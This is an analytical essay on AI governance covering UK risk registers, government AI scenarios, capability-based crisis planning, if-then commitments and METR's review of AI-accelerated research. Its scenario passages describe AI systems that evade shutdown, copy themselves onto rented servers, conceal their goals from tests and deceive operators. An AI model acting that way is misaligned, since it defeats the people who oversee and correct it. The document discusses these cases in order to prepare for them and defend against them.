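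Those decades depend on uncertain inputs, as Acemoglu and Lensman stress, and just as much on their other assumptions, so they are not a forecast or a timetable. The model requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, here 4% a year, which excludes the explosive growth that some forecasters expect from human-level AI. They also assume that society is risk-neutral and that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether one sector or every sector has adopted the technology. The last assumption is reasonable for some hazards, since evaluators can discover that a model writes malicious code before anyone uses it widely. But errors like those of the warm-sounding chatbots may come to light only in use. If early use teaches people how to use AI safely, a government should want some early adoption as an experiment.

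The model also covers only adoption. A laboratory can build a dangerous system that no sector has adopted, and slowing adoption in banks and schools would not reduce that risk. The model therefore supports delay much more strongly for rules about where people may use AI than for rules about what companies may develop.

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that companies adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage it may cause. Sectors also sometimes adopt it in the wrong order, since disinformation that is profitable for a social media platform may be disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but it requires detailed knowledge of the harms. A uniform tax slows every sector down but cannot change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman instead propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors may adopt freely while high-damage sectors must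 wait until a set date. They see a similar approach in the European Union's decision to regulate high-risk uses more strictly. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to draw the line between sectors, because risk can vary more between tasks within a sector than from one sector to another. For example, an insurer might use AI to read scanned forms or to decide who gets paid, and a ban on AI in insurance would delay both.

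## British scenarios and capability lists for planning without probabilities

Acemoglu and Lensman could calculate a rate of adoption only because they assumed a 20% chance of disaster. The British government's main method for deciding which emergencies to prepare for also requires an estimate of how likely each one is. Two projects from the summer of 2026, one official and one by outside researchers, show how far a government can plan without such estimates.

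### Ranking national risks by likelihood and impact

The National Security Risk Assessment is the British government's classified list of the most serious emergencies and threats facing the country. Its public version is the National Risk Register, and the latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. For each risk, a government department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely ones. The department then estimates the scenario's likelihood and scores its impact on areas including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and officials plot the results on a grid. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register contains 95 risks in five likelihood bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. A pandemic from an unknown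 pathogen has the top impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, a paper from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, argue that this method excludes the kind of risk that advanced AI poses. They say it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and anything with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Both figures appear in an undated Cabinet Office document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published. A risk enters the assessment only if it could credibly occur within two years, which generally means at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. Attacks can qualify without a numerical probability if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry them out.

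The two-year figure applied to all risks in September 2019, when the government described the assessment to Parliament in the Cabinet Office's *Emergencies* (2019). By the 2022 assessment, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments were still looking two years ahead for malicious risks, but five years ahead for non-malicious ones such as accidents and severe weather. The 2026 guide gives the same periods but does not mention the 1 in 100,000 floor, so it is unclear whether officials still apply it.

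Advanced AI would be well above that floor if officials accepted almost any published forecast. A one in a thousand chance of an AI system escaping control next year, for example, would be a hundred times the floor. But a department has to defend its estimate, and the Cabinet Office document also allows officials to exclude a risk when they lack the evidence to assess it. Hilton warned a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the assessment does not capture well the risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

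The time limit is a bigger obstacle because it can be shorter than the time a government needs to build capacity. Suppose officials see no serious danger before 2035 and the necessary capacity takes four years to build. With a five-year window, the risk enters the assessment in 2030 and the capacity is ready in 2034 if work starts at once. With a two-year window, the risk enters in 2033 and the capacity is ready in 2037, two years too late. It isn't obvious which window should apply to an AI system that deceives its operators. Treating it as an accident gives officials the five-year window but requires a probability, while treating it as an attack requires only evidence of intent and capability but limits them to two years.

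The government also classes AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, which means one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks are in a separate document, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, which has 26 entries. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had already objected to AI's absence from the acute risks in the 2023 register. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that such scenarios were in a separate AI risk register at the science department. AI is still classed as chronic in the July guide, although departments must now show how it worsens acute risks such as cyberattacks. The chronic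 label suits a slow loss of jobs or public trust, but not a sudden event such as a model copying itself onto rented servers over a weekend.

The method has already failed once. Pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not anticipate the symptomless transmission that defined Covid-19. Tim Watson, a cybersecurity professor, warned in the House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021) that optimising for a list of specific disasters often damages general resilience. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) says the government is reviewing the method, partly to consider more than one scenario per risk, and will make changes from 2027.

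### Testing plans against many futures

Conventional planners predict first and act afterwards. They give each possible future a probability p, estimate the value v of a plan in that future, and choose the plan with the highest total of p × v. The alternative, decision-making under deep uncertainty, drops the probabilities. Analysts decide what result would be good enough, try each plan in a wide range of futures, and count how often it succeeds:

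robustness = futures in which the plan is good enough / futures tested

Planners then study the futures in which a plan fails and try to repair it. They also agree on signposts, observable conditions that would make them revisit the plan. Mengesha and colleagues name American defence planning, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection as fields that already work this way. They add a second criterion, low-cost protection against the most severe futures. Without it, planners could accept a plan that succeeds in 99 mild futures but fails in the most damaging one.

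Counting every future once doesn't get rid of probabilities entirely, because it gives the same answer as assigning them all equal probability. Whoever chooses the futures therefore also sets their probabilities. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once derived a list of national capabilities from 15 planning scenarios. Twelve of the scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards it at the expense of other threats.

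### Five British scenarios for 2030

The British government set out its own scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science wrote with the AI Security Institute and the science department and published on 15 June 2026. It starts from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who develops it and has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. The office scored each on a scale of one to five and combined them into five scenarios on three technological trajectories. In 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks if progress slows, matches most people at most of these tasks if progress continues, and outperforms experts at virtually all of them if progress takes off.

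| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The office assigns no likelihoods to the scenarios and expects the real future to combine elements of several. It leaves out any response by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and see which ones would work. It advises policymakers not to fixate on the arrival of AGI, because AI could transform society well before then.

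The scenarios still assume dates. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts from 2029, only three years after publication. Each narrative stops in 2030 and is followed by only a short outlook to 2040. The scenarios are therefore more useful to planners who accept the early forecasts than to those who accept the expert panel's median of 2050.

The office was sensible not to extrapolate from a single trend, as its own figures for METR's time horizon show. It reports that the horizon, at about 50% success, rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This implies a doubling about every three months, but the annex gives a doubling time of about seven months. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months until January 2030, AI could complete tasks that take a person about seven months of full-time work, which fits the middle trajectory. Doubling every three months would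 give tasks of several hundred working years. That fits only Take-Off, and a time horizon that long may not be meaningful.

The Government Office for Science had hurriedly produced an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. It took five uncertainties with two extremes each, discarded the implausible combinations to cut 32 to 13, and asked experts to vote for the five most diverse and informative. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) presents the results, which range from "AI Disappoints" to "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", in which one system may have become so general that nobody can evaluate it for every use. The 2026 set treats labour displacement as a separate uncertainty and adds a fairly optimistic scenario, Augmented Growth. In 2023 the office had deliberately left out largely favourable scenarios.

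The slowest scenario also assumes much more progress than it did in 2023. In AI Disappoints, from the 2023 set, systems had improved only somewhat since the early 2020s. In Slow Burn, from the later set, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. Both scenarios have a capability score of 1, but the scores are relative to the AI of the day, so comparing them across the two sets would be misleading. A testing body that had planned for the bottom of the 2023 range would already be behind.

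The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development uses four scenarios for AI progress to 2030: it stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The British scenarios don't include a stall, since even their lowest capability score means systems substantially better than today's. A stall would be the easiest case for assurance, because evaluators could finish developing their methods before the models changed.

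Departments can still supply their own likelihoods when scenarios leave them out. When the health department adapted the 2026 scenarios, it treated high AI capability as a baseline and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the strategic question for health was how to deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether it would exist. This makes sense for a stress test, but a plan based on it would not have been tested against a slowdown in AI progress.

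### What each scenario would demand of assurance

In the Slow Burn scenario, agents sometimes delete their users' documents or attackers take control of them, but defences contain most of the harm. Banks and professional firms would need audits of particular products more than tests for catastrophic abilities. Tests would stay useful for longer. The main danger would be that ministers close their frontier testing team after several quiet years. The office warns that slower progress could leave institutions more surprised by a later breakthrough.

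Open Frontier has the same capability score but would require a very different testing body, so agreeing on timelines does not settle what kind of body to build. In this scenario, many companies and countries compete, and anyone can download a strong model and remove its safeguards. Rogue systems have gathered resources and evaded shutdown. Agreements to test models from a few American laboratories before release would miss much of this. Evaluators would have to examine models after publication, including Chinese ones whose developers largely ignore Western rules, and someone would have to trace and stop rogue systems.

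In the Augmented Growth scenario, Britain and its allies have common safety standards, but it is hard to confirm that countries comply with them. Assurance would therefore partly involve international inspection. Companies have also adopted AI widely, which would require a lot of ordinary auditing.

In the Transformation Economy scenario, there are only two leading developers, both American. Britain therefore has few laboratories to examine, but it depends on them and has little leverage if they refuse access. AI agents complete whole projects while people approve only the high-level decisions, so an auditor would have to check long sequences of work and the connections between AI and critical systems such as payments.

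Most current testing would fail in the Take-Off scenario because the leading system conceals its goals, its reasoning is too opaque to verify, and attempts to fix it appear to work. A good result on a behavioural test would be very weak evidence that the system is safe. A partnership between the US government and the leading companies controls the system and gives Britain limited access only after several months, when the system may already run critical infrastructure. Britain would need ways to detect deception that don't rely on a model's answers, plans for containing a system that fails, and a right to early access, negotiated before 2029.

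Staff who can test agents would be useful in all five worlds, as would monitoring after release. The 2023 report listed three "low regret" areas: reducing bias, spreading AI skills and international collaboration. Testing capacity was not among them, though the report did call for new approaches to evaluation.

### Turning scenarios into a list of capabilities

A minister could read all five narratives and still not know what to fund. Mengesha and colleagues try to address this with capability-based planning, which defence planners use to work out what their forces must be able to do across many possible conflicts.

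The researchers begin with four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks. For each class they define three axes with two values each. For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI is concentrated or diffuse, whether the harm is tangible or intangible, and whether recursive self-improvement has occurred. This gives eight combinations per class, or 32 in all. The researchers gathered scenarios from published work to cover the combinations, and when several fitted the same one they chose the more severe. Because they wanted variety, they did not select scenarios by likelihood. The paper lists the size of the library as 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another.

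The researchers define a capability as a function that a government can apply to a target. "Contain × deployment", for example, is the ability to cut off an AI system that is in use. They list 65 capabilities as requirements and leave it to later work to audit which ones any particular country has.

Raters then judge each capability in each scenario, and write down their reasons before giving scores. Three of the criteria are yes-or-no gates and two are three-point scales:

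- Applicable (A): the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- Deployable (D): a competent government could use it in time without specific preparation.
- Necessary (N): it has no realistic substitute, and the response fails without it.
- Effectiveness (E): from 1, which makes no noticeable difference, to 3, which changes the course of the crisis.
- Externalities (X): from 1, which costs only money and effort, to 3, which causes harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk.

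Finally, the government chooses a decision rule to turn the ratings into a ranking. The no-regret rule counts the scenarios in which A is yes, E is at least 2 and X is at most 2. The decisive-only rule differs only in requiring E to be at least 3, and the do-no-harm rule only in requiring X to be 1. The load-bearing rule counts the scenarios in which the capability is necessary and E is at least 2, regardless of X. The worst-case rule applies the load-bearing test to existential scenarios only.

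The table below takes "contain × deployment" through the no-regret rule. Both the scenarios and the ratings are invented for illustration.

| Scenario | A | E | X | Passes no-regret rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud servers | Yes | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Terrorists run a downloaded model on their own computers | Yes | 1 | 1 | No, because the cut-off has no effect |
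| A faulty model controls hospital and payment systems | Yes | 3 | 3 | No, because the cut-off harms too many people |
| Thieves steal a model that nobody has yet put into use | No | – | – | No, because there is nothing to cut off |

The capability passes in one of four scenarios, so it scores 25%. It would also score 25% under decisive-only, but zero under do-no-harm, because even in the first scenario the cut-off affects the cloud company's other customers. A government that wants to avoid harming bystanders would put it at the bottom of the list, even without new evidence about AI.

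"No-regret" has a narrower meaning here than in RAND's framework. Every scenario in Mengesha and colleagues' library is a crisis, and their rule leaves out cost, so a capability can score 100% and still waste money if no crisis occurs. An X of 2 also stands for significant side effects, which many people would regret.

### What the pilot found

The researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice, instead of using a panel of experts. They say readers should "hold lightly" the specific ranking, and that a full exercise would take thousands of judgements.

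Most rules produced similar rankings, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top under nearly all of them. Decisive-only was the exception. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios, because coordination helps in many crises but seldom resolves one, while "contain × deployment" scored highest, at 32%. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the pattern holds in a full exercise, a government could act before deciding how much risk it will accept. But decisive-only and do-no-harm are stricter versions of no-regret, and worst-case is a stricter version of load-bearing, so some of the agreement comes from the design of the rules.

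The pilot also suggests that governments cannot improvise much. The researchers judged that all but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could put together at short notice was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biology (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing institutions can provide some of what is needed.

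In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. If that is right, a government with most of them may be little better off than a government with none. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 were ready would be only about 28% (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). The response would also not work until the slowest of the 12 had been built. However, this finding depends on a broad definition of "indispensable", which includes capabilities whose loss makes the response fail only by disabling other measures that depend on them. In another scenario, about winning the race to AGI, none of the 13 was indispensable.

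Nine of the 13 capabilities were useful in global catastrophes that did not threaten human survival. Only existential scenarios required the other four, the abilities to contain computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure.

The researchers also compared their library with the government's five worlds. Every crisis could happen in at least two of them, but only 14% could happen in Slow Burn, so the library is weighted towards fast timelines even though nobody entered a date. The researchers conclude that the resulting capabilities are no-regret across the government's range of futures. That is too strong, because a minister who expects slow progress could reasonably decline to prepare for most of the crises.

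### The National Capabilities Assessment

Britain's existing National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how prepared the government is for emergencies, could take on this work. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, had a dedicated team to challenge its findings, with support from the Government Office for Science. The Cabinet Office says it is now dealing with the systemic weaknesses the review identified.

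The review measured preparedness against the reasonable worst-case scenarios in a set of national planning assumptions. The government plans for consequences that many emergencies share, which covers part of the danger from AI. Engineers who can restore power after a storm can also restore it after an AI agent has shut down the grid. But they cannot order a cloud company to switch off the servers the agent is running on, and a review built around storms, pandemics and terrorist attacks gives officials little reason to identify who has that authority.

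Mengesha and colleagues say the assessment is Britain's only current way to prepare for acute AI emergencies, because the risk register treats AI as a chronic risk. They found no body responsible for working out which AI capabilities the government needs across departments. They recommend that the government take two low-cost steps, naming a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance and checking whether its existing contacts with laboratories, vendors and allied regulators would work in an emergency.

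### Deciding when to invest

Mengesha and colleagues' method identifies which capabilities a government should hold but not when it should invest in them. They left timing out deliberately and call this a real limit. The deployable gate partly addresses timing, since a government has to build in advance whatever it cannot improvise. How far in advance depends on lead times, which they did not estimate.

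Two capabilities could have identical scores but need very different start dates. Naming a lead agency might take a few weeks, while establishing a legal power to shut down computing facilities, with staff who know how to use it, could take several years. The right time to start therefore depends on when a planner expects dangerous systems, so the disagreement over timelines still matters when a finance ministry asks which year's budget should fund the work.

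Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments revisit the scenarios and ratings at signposts agreed in advance, but they don't propose specific ones. Without such signposts, the American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s were still shaping the national capability list long after the threats had changed.

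## Using capability thresholds in place of dates

Since late 2023, AI developers have been naming abilities in advance, such as guiding a novice through building a biological weapon, and promising certain precautions once a model has them. Such an ability is called a capability threshold, and the promise is called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer that doesn't have the precautions ready must delay releasing the model and, if necessary, stop developing it.

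Capability thresholds appeal to a government divided over forecasts because nobody has to agree on a date. An official who expects a dangerous capability next year can sign the same commitment as one who expects it in 2060. The sceptic expects the commitment to require little beyond regular testing, and if the capability arrives sooner, everyone has already agreed what to do.

### A threshold, a test and enough warning

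A commitment works only if evaluators can measure the threshold, tests can detect when a model is nearing it, and the response takes less time than the warning allows. Karnofsky's main example shows how hard each of these is. His threshold is a model's ability to advise an attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Evaluators need such details to measure the threshold, because even a good textbook helps an attacker a little.

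Nobody can test directly whether such people would succeed. Evaluators could ask volunteers to do comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism, some with the model's help and some without, but this is slow and expensive. Most evaluators in 2024 used sets of questions, which are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but doing well does not show that a model has reached it. Evaluators can also underestimate a model by prompting it poorly, or overestimate one that has memorised the answers.

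The response has two parts. The developer may release the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. Both take time, so the alarm has to go off before a model reaches the threshold. Karnofsky calls this margin a buffer, and a simple formula gives its minimum size:

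buffer = speed of progress × (gap between tests + time to test and decide + lead time of the response)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best model's score on a weapons test rises by one point a month. Evaluators test every three months, they and the managers need a month to reach a decision, and the precautions take a year to build. The warning level then has to be set 16 points below the threshold. If progress doubles in speed, the score rises those 16 points in eight months. Testing, deciding and building could still take 16 months, so the model could have the dangerous ability eight months before the precautions are ready.

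The commitment therefore needs an estimate of how fast AI is improving, but not an arrival date. It also suits companies better than governments, whose responses usually take longer. A government can use a threshold to decide when to exercise a power it already has, but a threshold is a poor guide to when to start creating a new one. If a government needed four years to pass a law and set up an inspectorate, the buffer would have to be 52 points even at the original rate of improvement, and current models might already be within it.

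### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic has a threshold for the speed of AI progress, because faster AI research shortens the warning for every other dangerous ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the wording from version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated April 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and if the automation of research could plausibly explain much of the difference.

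Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

To double AI progress, AI must speed up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). AI research improves algorithms but does not directly add computing power, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times. The easy ideas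 also run out sooner, so after several months the speed-up needed may be about tenfold. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from the company's internal models.

### METR's assessment

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw the company's forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic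 had invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

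METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders could not have made this estimate of the pace from released models. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, in the documentation for one of Anthropic's smaller models, was about 1.7 times, and that it rose to 1.9 times because of newer internal models.

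Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could disclose the removals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason is sensible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the danger worse. But according to Cotra, the cuts include METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, and according to Mowshowitz, they include its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on whether AI is causing the acceleration and whether the acceleration will continue. METR adds that much of the evidence it saw has several plausible interpretations,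 so full publication might not have settled either question.

### The August risk report

In August, Anthropic published an account describing a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. METR read the private version, which was less confident. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

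METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. If so, Anthropic took almost four months to declare the crossing. In the invented example above, that delay would use up a quarter of the buffer at normal speed and half of it at double speed.

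METR (2026) had also found that the previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Both reviews found fault with how the company reasoned from evidence the public could not see, which is a good argument for outside checks even when the company's overall conclusion is sound.

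### A threshold met on expectation

In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the new wording, in which the company bases its decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it has observed from current ones. In the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the amendment, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

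Four days before the amendment, Cotra had argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She was applying the policy's newer wording, in force since July, which by her summary compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The April version compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect today without AI.

The difference matters when AI causes only part of the acceleration. On METR's central figures, progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be about 1.18 times the old rate (1 + 0.2 × 0.9), so AI has multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18). On these figures, Anthropic would be close to the July threshold but well short of the April one.

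The word "expect" gives the company a reason to act early. Anterola and colleagues explain that a threshold based only on observation detects a jump after the fact, because researchers had to build the model that shows the jump before they could use it. By the time the scores show a doubling, that model is already helping to build its successor.

But "expect" also brings back the disagreement over forecasts that thresholds were supposed to avoid. An auditor can check a past rate of progress against dated scores, but checking an expectation requires judging a forecast of how good the next models will be and how much of the improvement will come from AI. Two people with the same access and different timelines could reasonably give opposite answers. If-then commitments always involved some forecasting, since Karnofsky recommended that companies predict when they will reach a threshold so that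 they can hire enough staff to prepare. In Anthropic's case, however, the forecast helps determine whether the company has met the condition.

Forecasters, in turn, have revised their dates because of METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that, before 2029, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. He and his co-authors now all think this will probably happen in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The new forecasts and Anthropic's declaration both depend heavily on the company's internal data, so a minister would be wrong to treat them as independent warnings.

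### Thresholds that differ between companies

Anterola and colleagues compared how the three leading companies define dangerous acceleration, and proposed a minimum that all of them could accept.

| Source | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Twice the rate of progress expected without significant AI contributions, plausibly because of automated research |
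| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Use of the model makes AI progress "substantially" faster than historical rates |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model brings a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Proposed common minimum | The model makes progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months |

The doubling and the fivefold increase are closer than they look, because a year at double speed and three months at five times the normal speed each bring twelve months of extra progress. But a company has to be much further into the acceleration to reach a factor of five.

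To apply the minimum, an auditor divides the gain in a company's capability score by the time between two of its leading models, then compares the result with a fixed baseline from an earlier trend. The baseline has to be fixed because a steadily accelerating company would otherwise keep raising it. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier. This is a gain of 43.6 points a year. The baseline, taken from two older models, was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast as before, which is below the proposed threshold.

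METR's later estimate of about two would not raise an alarm under this common minimum either, although Anthropic has declared its own threshold met. A government that used the minimum as its only trigger could audit the measure, but it would be warned later than the company was. Anterola and colleagues would let companies set stricter thresholds.

Some policies lack thresholds that others include. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy left its threshold for cyberattacks undecided, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. OpenAI has two levels for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind has one. Of twelve company policies that METR compared in 2025, nine contained capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies differ in how often they test, how large a buffer they leave, and whether their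 strongest response is to pause development or to delete the model.

A common standard would make these policies comparable, but a bad one could be worse than several competing ones. Anterola and colleagues could not produce a defensible figure for biological risk because there is too little evidence. For cyberattacks, they had to guess important inputs, such as how much more harm a model does when anyone can download it. Regulators have mostly used simpler proxies such as computing power, for which the European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

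### Promises that companies can revise

The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment that a cautious person might have written in 2020, to pause AI development if a model shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour or come close, and development has continued. The post argues that companies should honour the commitments they would have made then.

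The imagined threshold is too vague to test. A model that deceives an evaluator in an artificial exercise may pose little danger, and people in 2020 could not have known which behaviours would matter. Even so, a company that writes its own thresholds can reword or drop them as its models approach them. Sometimes it has good reasons, but outsiders have trouble telling these from convenient ones.

The planned response to crossing a threshold can change too. When Karnofsky wrote in 2024, Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing deployment and development if it could not meet its safety standards. Version 3.0 makes slowing down depend on what rivals do. In a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote, the company calls safety "a collective action problem" because the overall risk depends on several developers. In September 2026, while METR's evaluators were working inside his company, Amodei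 called on the whole industry to slow the pace of improvement. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the October share filing to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will not slow down alone. On his reading, Anthropic also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless AI can take over the work of improving itself.

Anthropic's position has some logic, because if the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the danger arrives at about the same time and the careful developer has less influence over it. Karnofsky anticipated this and suggested that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause for when a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. But the clause is most likely to apply in a close race, which is also when a pause would matter most. It makes an if-then commitment depend on whether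 competitors also stop, as well as on what the model can do. A government can require every developer in its jurisdiction to stop, which a single company cannot do.

### Whether indicators should trigger automatic responses

A government could write its own thresholds into law so that companies and ministers could not ignore them. Sarma and colleagues at RAND, who sort policies by how much they depend on timelines, doubt that indicators should trigger automatic responses. The table lists the disputes and policy areas from their review, along with the evidence relevant to each and who is likely to hold it.

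| Question | Indicator | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can current methods lead to human-level AI? | Success on problems unlike anything in the training data | Evaluators with unpublished problems |
| Does a model threaten security? | Demonstrated dangerous ability, ideally found before release | The developer, unless it gives evaluators access |
| Is AI displacing workers? | Job losses and changes in wages | Employers and statistical offices |
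| Is AI improving itself? | AI doing most of the research at a leading laboratory | The developer |

METR's figures show why an automatic trigger would be risky. Several defensible methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so whether a law imposing a pause at a factor of two applied would have depended on which method an official chose. Companies could also influence the result. Anterola and colleagues point out that if auditors go by release dates, a developer can make its progress look slower by delaying a release.

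Leaving everything to judgement also has a drawback, because ministers facing a powerful industry can always find a reason to wait for more data. A government could reduce both problems by making only inexpensive, reversible measures automatic. For example, when a company's progress reached 1.5 times its earlier rate, the law could require it to admit outside evaluators and report to the regulator every month. A false alarm would take up some of the company's staff time. Ministers would still decide whether to order a pause, but they would have better information and could not claim that nobody had warned them.

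### What a state would need to verify and enforce thresholds

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, studied the similar problem of when an AI incident should go to international authorities. They wrote eight criteria and applied them to ten incidents. Five incidents called for escalation, two for a lower-level alert, and three for no international response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for near misses and for small harms that add up across many people.

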